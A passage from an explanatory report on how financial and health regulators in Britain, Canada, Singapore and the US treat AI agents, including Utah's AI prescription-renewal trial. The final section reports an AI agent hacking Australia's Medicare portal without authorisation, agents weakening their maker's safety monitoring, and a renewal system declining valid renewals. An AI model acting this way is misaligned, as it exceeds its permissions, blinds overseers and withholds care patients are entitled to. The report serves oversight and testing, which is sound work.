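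One agent can also fall under several regulators. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that uses personal data to commit fraud on a streaming platform, a case that could involve the financial, data-protection, communications and competition regulators.

**The senior managers regime** makes named people answerable for a financial firm's conduct. The most senior people need a regulator's approval before they start, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can fine or ban that manager, but it must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

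Suppose the refund agent pays thousands of customers twice. The manager responsible for payments would have a reasonable defence if she had read the test results, asked for reports of blocked calls and acted on them, but a poor one if she had relied on the supplier's brochure. The regime partly addresses the American worry that nobody can name the person accountable for an agent, because a British bank always has a responsible senior manager, even though she may not know that the agent exists.

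**The Consumer Duty** applies to firms that serve retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. They must also monitor how customers fare and put problems right. If the refund agent turns down valid claims more often when customers write in poor English, the bank should find and correct this, even if every tool call complied with the refund rules. To see the pattern, the bank would need the customers' messages and the outcomes as well as the log of tool calls.

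The Duty also affects how a bank should respond to its test results. Once a test has shown that a planted instruction can make the agent pay a stranger, the bank would struggle to argue that such a loss was unforeseeable.

### What the FCA expects of firms that use agents

On 24 November 2026, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA warned that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity".

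Albu reports that a regulated firm is responsible for any agent it has bought and must be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress.

The refund agent's £200 limit and a list of its tools would show how much autonomy it has. Unlike a monthly replay of the log, a guardrail is a real-time control.

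The reference to stress probably won't get the attention it deserves. Suppose a hotel chain collapses and 30,000 customers ask for refunds in one day, 3,000 of them for more than £200. Reviewers using the best screen in the approval experiment took 33 seconds per approval. At that rate, the 3,000 larger refunds would take 27.5 hours to approve. Supervisors under that pressure might well approve everything. If the payments database also slows down, a guardrail that denies a refund whenever data is missing could stop all the refunds. The bank should decide in advance who will help with approvals and what happens to the cases that have to wait.

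The FCA also expects firms to consider the resilience of their commercial partners. If the agent runs on a supplier's model, the bank needs a way to pay refunds while that model is unavailable.

These expectations leave the design to the firm. The FCA has separately collected examples of good and poor practice. It also thinks agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to O'Hanlon (2026) in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*.

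### Customers who send agents of their own

A bank may soon deal with AI agents that it did not build or buy. For example, a consumer's personal agent, such as Meta's Muse, might dispute a hotel charge on her behalf.

On 30 October 2026, the four regulators in the DRCF issued a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents and how the regulators will work together (DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, 2026). On 16 November they wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market (DRCF, 2026). Some firms had contacted regulators early, but the regulators complained in the letter that "engagement has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

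The FCA's November expectations cover the bank's side. Albu lists four things a firm should work out when a customer's agent contacts it. The table adds an interpretation of what could settle each one if the agent requests a £150 refund.

| What the bank has to establish | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether it is dealing with an agent | A key or token that belongs to the agent, separate from the customer's password |
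| Which consents are in place | A dated permission from the customer that names the agent |
| What the agent may do | Limits in the token, such as refunds to the original card only |
| How the customer can get support | A way to withdraw the permission and reach an employee |

The easiest arrangement for the customer is to give the agent her banking password, but this produces the worst record, because the bank's log shows her signing in and asking for the refund herself. A bank that refuses to deal with agents may encourage password sharing, since some customers will do it anyway. Offering agents separate, narrower access seems safer.

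The FCA has also told firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on. Its guidance for consumers describes several ways to delegate, such as approving each transaction or letting the agent act within limits set in advance, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). A signed payment mandate could record those limits, but the bank would still have to decide whether to accept the payment.

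### When a technology company needs authorisation

In Britain, a business generally commits a criminal offence if it carries on a regulated financial activity without authorisation or an exemption. Parliament decides which activities are regulated, regardless of what a company calls itself.

Financial advice from an AI agent can require authorisation even if the agent never handles money. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting, which is a useful first test but too simple to cover such advice.

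A company probably needs no authorisation to offer an app that explains how personal loans work. If the app starts introducing users to lenders, the company may be acting as a credit broker. If it then orders repayments from a user's bank account, the company may be providing a payment service. The company might have added each function in an ordinary software update, which is why the FCA warns that a product can come to need authorisation as it develops. The company should therefore check its legal position whenever it gives the agent a new tool, just as a bank should check its guardrail.

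Personal context makes it harder to tell general information from advice. "Funds that track an index usually have low fees" is general information. If the model has a record that the user is 58 and has £20,000 in savings, and tells her to put it in a particular fund, that looks much more like advice. The FCA acknowledges that such questions can be complex. It expects AI providers to state the limits of their models' financial information clearly and to back these disclaimers with operational safeguards. A disclaimer would therefore not be enough if the model went on recommending funds.

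### UK Finance's objection

A year before these expectations appeared, UK Finance, a banking trade body that represents about 300 firms, published *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025). UK Finance supported using existing rules for agents, but told the regulators that in several places it was unclear what those rules required.

Liability is the most difficult issue. When several agents act in a chain, one agent's mistake can spread to the others, and it may be hard to find where the failure began. UK Finance cites British rules on payment scams as an example. A bank must normally reimburse a customer whom a fraudster has tricked into sending money, unless she was grossly negligent. If the fraudster tricks her agent instead, it is unclear how her use of an agent affects that test.

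UK Finance says human-in-the-loop requirements may be "fundamentally at odds" with agents, which are meant to act without human input. It would prefer risk-based supervision, in which people check outputs and outcomes rather than every step. Firms are unsure how fully they must explain a decision that several agents made together. They may also struggle to get the documents they need from suppliers, although regulators expect them to check bought-in models as thoroughly as their own.

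The trade body nonetheless asked the regulators to discuss the problems with firms rather than issue guidance yet. This request is somewhat at odds with its call for clarity. A detailed rule written in 2025 could have tied banks to a design that was soon out of date, but a bank in a dispute with a customer can't rely on a past discussion with its regulator.

The 2026 statements answer only part of the objection. They make the regulated firm and its senior managers responsible to the FCA, but don't settle whether the bank, the customer or the maker of the customer's agent bears the loss. If the customer allowed her agent to spend £160 and a planted instruction made it spend £400, the bank still has to work out whether she authorised the payment. As the law firm Wiggin notes, the DRCF had acknowledged in its March paper that greater autonomy and cascading errors "may make it harder to establish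 responsibility". The FCA tells firms to weigh their liabilities before they accept an agent's payment, which leaves much of this problem with them.

The FCA's emphasis on suitable controls for human oversight fits the risk-based approach that UK Finance wanted, but the FCA does not specify how many decisions a person must approve. A bank that lets its agent pay up to £200 without approval will have to justify that limit itself. The problem with suppliers may even have become more pressing, because a bank must now show that it understands a system that its maker may not want to explain.

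The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, technology providers and policymakers, but Stan reports that the FCA has not set a date.

### Canada's Guideline E-23

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises the country's banks and many of its insurers. Its *Guideline E-23* sets out how OSFI expects them to manage the risks of their models, but it is not a law. The current version applies only to deposit-taking institutions, according to Mondaq. A new version, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and foreign branches.

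The guideline defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, that processes input data to generate results. An agent built on a language model clearly fits this definition, and a formal guardrail might too, since someone uses judgement to set a limit such as $200. The American guidance leaves out both. Some institutions asked for a narrower definition, but OSFI replied that it had kept the definition "intentionally broad" and that institutions should match their effort to each model's risk.

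**The inventory** must list every model that carries more than negligible risk, including those bought from suppliers. The institution has to keep it accurate, update it when a model or its use changes, and should keep retired models listed for a reasonable period. If a Canadian bank gives its refund agent a tool for goodwill credits, the use of the language model has changed even though the model is the same, so the bank should update the entry and consider whether the agent's risk rating still fits. To keep the entry accurate, the bank also needs its supplier to announce changes to the model. The law firm Torys (2025) advises suppliers to expect heavier demands from Canadian institutions.

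The documentation should explain how to set up and run the model and describe its limitations, data sources, assumptions and methods. It should also cover the role of expert judgement and the developers' tests. For an agent, it would make sense to include the instructions, tool descriptions and permissions, because a change to any of these can alter what the agent does. People who did not develop the model, either the bank's own staff or an outside party, must then review it.

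A model's autonomy affects several of these duties. It is a factor in the model's risk rating, along with complexity, the reliability of its data and its effect on customers, and it can affect how explainable the model has to be. OSFI expects the owner of an autonomous or "black box" model to consider whether it needs alternative controls when setting out the case for using it. A guardrail could be one such control.

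However, a good guardrail would not necessarily lower the agent's rating. Institutions rate a model by its inherent risk, the risk before any controls, and OSFI does not expect the remaining risk to drive how closely they govern the model. By contrast, a bank using the illustrative method in the American examiners' framework may consider human oversight when it chooses a tier. The Canadian approach seems safer, given that most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, but it gives a bank less credit for building strong controls. What counts as a control is also debatable. Lowering the $200 limit reduces the inherent risk if the bank treats the limit as part of the agent's intended use, but not if the limit is a control.

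The inventory and the documentation describe the agent, not each payment it makes, so the bank needs an audit trail as well.

### Singapore's guidelines and its framework for agents

On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing AI risk. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy.

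The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects financial institutions to make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks from a system's design to its retirement, and match their efforts to the level of risk (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). Institutions also remain accountable for AI that others develop, operate or provide (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). Britain and Canada largely share this position on third-party AI.

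The guidelines' sections on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027. Those on controls over the life of a system, and on the skills and resources to run it, follow a year later. It makes sense for a bank to identify its agents before it tries to control them all, but an agent that moves money needs a guardrail from its first day. A bank that already uses such an agent has no good reason to wait until 2028 to add one.

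MAS has yet to issue more detailed guidance on agents. It plans to ask the industry in 2027 what additional guidance would be useful, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Meanwhile, firms can use a toolkit that MAS and a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other companies completed in March 2026. The toolkit covers agents as well as older kinds of AI, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026).

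In July, MAS and the finance industry also proposed a framework of safeguards for AI agents (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*). Under the framework, agents in areas such as wealth management could face more safety checks before they carry out a task, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026).

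MAS has gone further than the FCA on customers' agents. In November 2026 it announced plans for a "Know Your Agent" protocol to help financial institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate (Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*). The name recalls the "know your customer" checks that banks already make. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said that many institutions had yet to set terms or channels for agents to use their services. UK Finance had supported protocols of this kind a year earlier. A shared protocol would help because a customer's agent may deal with several banks and could hardly carry a different kind of proof for each. It would not determine who pays when an agent with a valid mandate makes a mistake.

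Singapore's government has a separate, voluntary framework that covers AI agents in all sectors. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which oversees the country's digital industries, published it in January 2026. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and data before deployment, deciding when a person must approve an action, testing the agent, and giving users the information and training they need to use it responsibly. A bank could use the framework as a checklist for the refund agent while waiting for more specific guidance from MAS.

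| Document or regime | Who is covered | Are agents named? | Record or evidence expected | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK senior managers regime | Regulated financial firms and their senior managers | No | Statements of responsibilities; in a dispute, evidence of reasonable steps | In force |
| UK Consumer Duty | Regulated firms that serve retail customers | No | Evidence of how customers fare and what the firm put right | In force |
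| FCA expectations | Regulated firms; technology companies and social media platforms with agent products | Yes | Evidence that a firm understands an agent's autonomy, risks and controls | Published 24 November 2026, under existing rules |
| DRCF joint statement | Firms involved with personal agents | Yes | Depends on the existing law that applies | Published 30 October 2026, under existing law |
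| OSFI Guideline E-23 | All federally regulated financial institutions in Canada | Covered through the broad definition of a model, with autonomy as a risk factor | An inventory of models with more than negligible risk, and documentation for each | 1 May 2027 |
| MAS guidelines on AI risk | All financial institutions in Singapore | Yes | Evidence of clear accountability and of risk management, including for bought-in AI | 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 |
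| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Any organisation that chooses to follow it | Yes | Suggests defined limits, approval points and tests | January 2026, voluntary |

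## Rules for health care and medicines

A hospital that lets an agent read patients' records has to follow privacy law, and if the agent helps decide treatment, it may also count as a medical device. In the United States, HIPAA, a 1996 federal law, protects health data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices, along with the records that drug companies keep.

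### What HIPAA requires of an agent

HIPAA applies to health insurers, nearly all hospitals and doctors, and suppliers that handle patient data for them. It also covers employers' health plans. In June 2026, for example, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it had settled a ransomware investigation with the benefit plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts (HHS, 2026).

Suppose a hospital's agent reads a patient's chart and books her physiotherapy after a knee operation. The right-hand column is an interpretation of how HIPAA's main duties would apply to that agent.

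| Duty | What it would mean for the agent |
|---|---|
| Audit controls that record and examine activity | A log of every chart the agent opens and every booking it makes |
| Regular review of that activity | Someone checks for oddities, such as charts of patients with no appointment |
| A unique identity for each user | An account that the agent shares with no employee or other program |
| Minimum necessary access | The surgeon's referral, but not her psychiatric notes |
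| Contracts with suppliers | Written limits on what the model's host may do with her data |

In a hospital, reading a chart can break the law, so an agent's guardrails have to check lookups as well as changes. HIPAA doesn't list the fields a log must contain. An entry that shows only that the agent opened a chart might meet HIPAA's audit control requirement, but a privacy officer would also want to know which task required it.

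The minimum-necessary standard doesn't apply when one provider requests a patient's data from another to treat her. Within a hospital, managers still have to decide which roles need which data, and an agent that books physiotherapy needs much less than a surgeon. The safest design is a tool that returns only the referral and the patient's available times. If the tool returns the whole chart, all of it enters the model's input, including any psychiatric notes the model was instructed to ignore.

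If the hospital buys the agent from a software company that uses another firm's model, the hospital's contract must require the software company to protect the data, report breaches and impose the same restrictions on the model's host.

Alder (2026), in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*, reports that HHS issued a final rule changing the HIPAA Privacy Rule in November 2026, almost six years after proposing it. The changes are meant to support care coordination and strengthen patients' rights to their data. The proposal would have relaxed the minimum-necessary standard for some care coordination, so a hospital should check the final text before it sets an agent's permissions.

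HHS has not adopted the stricter HIPAA security rule it proposed in January 2025. The proposal would largely end the distinction between "required" safeguards and "addressable" ones, which an organisation may replace with a reasonable alternative. HHS now projects a decision in July 2027 instead of May 2026, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) describes the new date as only a planning estimate, and the existing rule applies in the meantime.

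The EHR Association, which represents makers of health-record software, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the proposal would require passwords to follow "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming a source. A hospital has little reason to wait for clarification before giving its agent a separate account and a log, because the existing rule already requires unique identities and audit controls.

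### Records in drug trials and factories

The FDA rule 21 CFR Part 11 sets conditions for the electronic records that drug companies must keep. Their systems need secure, computer-generated audit trails that show when an operator created, changed or deleted a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and make it available to FDA inspectors.

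Suppose an agent in a trial of a blood-pressure drug copies readings from clinic notes into the trial's database and enters 124 instead of 142. A nurse corrects the number the next day. The audit trail should show both values, when each was entered, and that the agent made the first entry and the nurse the second. The 124 would have to stay visible even if the agent had corrected the mistake itself within a second. As with brokers' records, a hash chain alone would not be enough.

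Part 11 requires the trail to record these actions "independently", which is a good reason not to rely on a log that the agent's own software writes. It also requires companies to validate their systems, which means showing that the systems work accurately and consistently. A company that uses a hosted model would need to keep the model on one version and repeat its tests before accepting a new one.

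An agent cannot sign a record under Part 11, because an electronic signature must belong to one individual and is equivalent to that person's handwritten signature. An agent in a tablet factory could compile a batch's record and point out that an oven ran two degrees too hot, but the company's quality unit decides whether to release the batch. If the agent signed with a manager's password, the record would falsely show that the manager had approved the batch.

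In 2003, the FDA announced that it would use discretion in enforcing some of Part 11, including the requirements on validation and audit trails. Companies still have to follow the underlying rules on trials and manufacturing, and an unreliable record can put them in violation of those rules.

### When an agent becomes a medical device

Software is generally a medical device under American law if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Administrative software is excluded, and so is software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions:

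- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

| What the agent does | Probable status |
|---|---|
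| Books a scan that a doctor ordered | Not a device |
| Suggests a lower dose of a diabetes drug to a doctor, and shows the kidney results and guideline behind it | Not a device |
| Interprets the scan | Device |
| Tells the patient to lower her dose | Device |
| Changes the dose itself | Device |

The FDA's current guidance on decision support, issued in January 2026, is more lenient than the 2022 version toward software that offers a single recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

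The condition about independent review is difficult for an agent built on a language model to meet, because the reason it gives for a recommendation may not be what led to it. A doctor can still check whether the kidney results and the guideline support the lower dose, so the agent should show this evidence directly and not only a summary. In an emergency, a doctor may have no time to check the evidence, which makes the condition harder to meet.

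A company normally needs new permission from the FDA before it makes a significant change to a device. Getting permission each time would be slow for an agent whose underlying model changes several times a year, so the law allows the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. The company submits a "predetermined change control plan", in which it describes the changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their risks.

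Suppose a company sells an agent that recommends doses. Its plan might allow a new model version if it makes no more errors than the old one on 2,000 test cases and recommends no overdoses. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release any version that passes. The plan would not cover a new tool that lets the agent send prescriptions by itself, because this would change what the device is for.

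### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions, which Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes as a national first. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company, under terms set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, and it can be extended once by up to a year.

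The agreement leaves federal law in force. A system that renews a prescription without a doctor makes the decision itself, so it does not seem to fit the exclusion for decision support. However, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system compares the label with dispensing records from Surescripts, a prescription network, and sends the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. If the answers meet its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

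**The permitted drugs** number about 190 and include common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as birth control. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases.

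| Phase | Patients | When a doctor reviews renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Before the pharmacy receives each one |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | After the system has issued each one |
| 3 | Everyone later | After issue, for a monthly sample of 5–10% |

Other accounts differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, for instance, describes phase two as a review of 10% of cases. A doctor who reviews every renewal soon after it is issued can still stop a 90-day supply early, while a sample would miss most individual mistakes.

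Doctronic's agreement with the state requires a record of every decision point in the system but doesn't list the fields. Doctronic also sends the state monthly figures on approvals, refusals and how often doctors agreed with the system, and must report complaints and any harm it learns of. However, the state waived the usual requirement that telehealth providers keep medical records and make them available to patients, so a patient who suffers a side effect might find it harder to establish what the system asked her.

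The prescriber's name is also weak evidence of human review, because the agreement protects doctors who only lend their names to renewals and rely on the system's decision. However, pharmacists learn that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor.

### What the results show

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. For 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one doctor agreed with the system.

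At these rates, the system would recommend renewal for 720 of 1,000 requests. The first doctor would accept about 655 of those and the second about 43 more, leaving 22 that neither accepted. Doctors considered the system overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, which would be 87 of the remaining 280.

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because only disputed renewals got a second opinion. A second doctor might have objected to some of the 655 renewals the first accepted. The reviewers worked with Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had failed to ask about. The state has begun an independent review.

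Axios earlier reported, from Doctronic's data, that the system matched doctors more than 99% of the time. In its proposal to the state, the company cites a similar figure, 99.2%, from its study of treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations. Urgent-care patients have different needs from patients renewing drugs for chronic conditions, so the study is weak evidence of how well the system handles renewals.

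About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The office rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at most in cases where the system and doctors disagreed. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office considered harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

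A small trial with no serious incidents is only mildly reassuring, especially while doctors approve every renewal. If none of the first 250 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases did, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%, or one patient in 417.

### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

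In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the trial's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, without which patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the call for suspension. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

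The state refused to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) stated that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that doctors were still checking every renewal, and that the state could cancel the trial at any time. Officials also invited the board to examine the data and have since set up a joint working group with the board.

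The doctors' checks are a good answer in phase one but a poor one in later phases, because the trial is designed to remove them. The state's May memorandum addresses the harder question of what information the system can get. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but not her kidney test results or whether a hospital doctor decided to stop one of the drugs. Officials pointed out that pharmacists and telehealth doctors also often renew prescriptions without full records, but conceded that such information matters most in chronic disease, which the trial covers.

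They still advised against requiring access to patients' records, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Instead, Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and would note the reason if they declined both.

The memorandum justified this partly by arguing that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which full records matter most. But it also recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and requiring recent laboratory results for some blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. These proposals weaken its argument, so the board's concern about missing information seems justified for at least part of the list.

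A formal guardrail could enforce several of the proposed rules. For the blood thinner apixaban, it could send the case to a doctor if the patient reports unusual bruising or a planned operation, or if there are no recent laboratory results on file. The laboratory condition is the most dependable because it doesn't rely on the patient to notice or report anything.

It is also unclear who would pay for a mistake. The memorandum proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not yet decided whether such a company bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

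ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah has added three trials, one of which involves first prescriptions for acne. A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal because no doctor has already chosen that drug for the patient.

### The same system in the European Union

If Doctronic offered its renewal system in the EU, it would have to comply with both medical device law and the AI Act. Device law puts software that informs treatment decisions in at least class IIa, which requires an assessment by an independent body. The AI Act classifies AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk, so its logging and human oversight requirements would apply from August 2028.

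The same body can check both sets of requirements in a single assessment, and one set of technical documents can cover them. The company would report most serious incidents under device law alone. The AI Act also lets a provider have planned changes assessed in advance, much as the FDA does. But in December 2025 the European Commission proposed that most of the Act's high-risk requirements should no longer apply directly to medical devices, so a company planning for 2028 cannot assume that this combination will last.

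## What incidents, inspections and surveys show about agents in use

Utah requires Doctronic to report monthly figures on its prescription system, but few other firms that use agents have to report anything similar. Outsiders learn about agents in use mainly from disclosed incidents, regulators' inspections and surveys.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

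Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach that the Australian government later released. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then turned to Services Australia's Medicare portal, where it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

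The table combines this timeline with dates that *The Guardian* reported, as relayed in *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks such incidents.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
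| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and notify Australia's cyber-intelligence agency | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and senior cyber officials know | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

OpenAI's records were good enough to reconstruct, weeks later, what the agent had done on the server. But the company found this breach only because it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after its agents were involved in a July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

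After documenting the breach, OpenAI took another 29 days to report it. The company says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It emailed its report to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They then spent several days confirming the vulnerability was real.

Fifty-four of the 92 days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, so the much-criticized choice of inbox can explain only part of the delay. An alarm during the run could have saved weeks, compared with days for a direct telephone call. A list of permitted websites might not have stopped the agent, because the portal was a sensible place to look for data on medical spending. A guardrail would have had to inspect the agent's requests and allow only ordinary searches.

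Banks that buy agents could face a similar delay. DORA requires a bank to notify its supervisor within 24 hours of becoming aware of a major incident, but that limit doesn't apply while only the supplier knows. The bank's contract should set a deadline for the supplier to report suspected incidents and name a contact who is available at all times.

OpenAI told Services Australia that its own review had found no evidence of access to patients' records, personal information or passwords. The agency could check this against its server's logs, just as a bank can compare an agent's log with its payments system. The government says the agent accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

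In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation. No regulated firm was using the agent involved to serve customers, so the breach is weak evidence about how often a bank's refund agent would misbehave, but it shows that a complete record can go unread for weeks.

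### How incidents come to light

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Its agents may have behaved worse in those months, or OpenAI may have examined those months more closely. On 20 October, the company also disclosed that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

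These cases can't establish a failure rate. Dividing 19 by billions of runs would give less than one case per 100 million runs, but many of those runs may have had no access to outside systems, and nobody knows how many incidents the review missed. More thorough review is also expensive. OpenAI put the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

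At the October parliamentary hearing where OpenAI apologised, Anthropic said a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the review was to find any that had occurred. A company could make such a claim more convincing by planting known breaches in the transcripts and reporting how many its reviewers found.

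Counting disclosed incidents can make the more careful firm look worse. Suppose one bank has a guardrail and checks its agent's log against its payments system every day. Its agent issues 20 wrong refunds in a year, and the bank finds 16. A second bank has neither control. Its agent issues 100 wrong refunds, and the bank finds only the 10 that customers complain about. If both banks publish everything they find, the first reports 16 incidents and the second reports 10.

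Some incidents at banks involve agents that the bank does not control. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. Guardrails on a bank's own agents would not stop an attacker's agent, so incident counts should separate attacks that use outside agents from incidents involving the bank's own.

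Disclosed incidents are most useful as test cases. A bank could recreate the Medicare breach in a test system by giving its agent a harmless research task, a website with a known weakness, and useful data the agent is not allowed to read. The bank could then check whether the guardrail blocks any attempt to read that data and how long its staff take to notice.

### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

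The FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI on 19 October 2026. They focus on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. A parliamentary committee had asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year because firms were struggling to apply existing rules to AI. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to show evidence.

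The FCA warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon (2026). A bank that has only the supplier's test report as evidence that its guardrail works cannot tell whether the guardrail suits its own payments system. If the supplier also keeps the only log, the bank depends on the supplier to discover and report a failure, as Services Australia depended on OpenAI.

MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports on the FCA's discussions with about 140 firms during 2025. Firms found it hard to assess whether their suppliers' use of AI was consistent with their own risk frameworks. A bank with this difficulty could start by testing the agent with planted instructions and duplicate refunds, because those tests don't require knowing how the supplier built the model.

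The examples in the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) come from contact with industry, supervisory work, and schemes in which firms test AI with the regulator's help, so they are not a random sample of British firms. Firms apply to join the schemes, so careless firms are probably under-represented. The FCA also asked for examples of good and bad practice through an online channel, according to the British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, but firms that respond can choose which of their mistakes to mention. Supervisory work is better evidence of poor practice because the regulator can choose which firms to examine.

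Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings about AI failings that the FCA has detected at more than 200 financial firms. That would be most of the firms examined if the FCA had looked at 250, but a small share if it had looked at 5,000. To tell how common a particular failing is, a reader needs to know how many firms the FCA examined, how it chose them, and how many had that failing.

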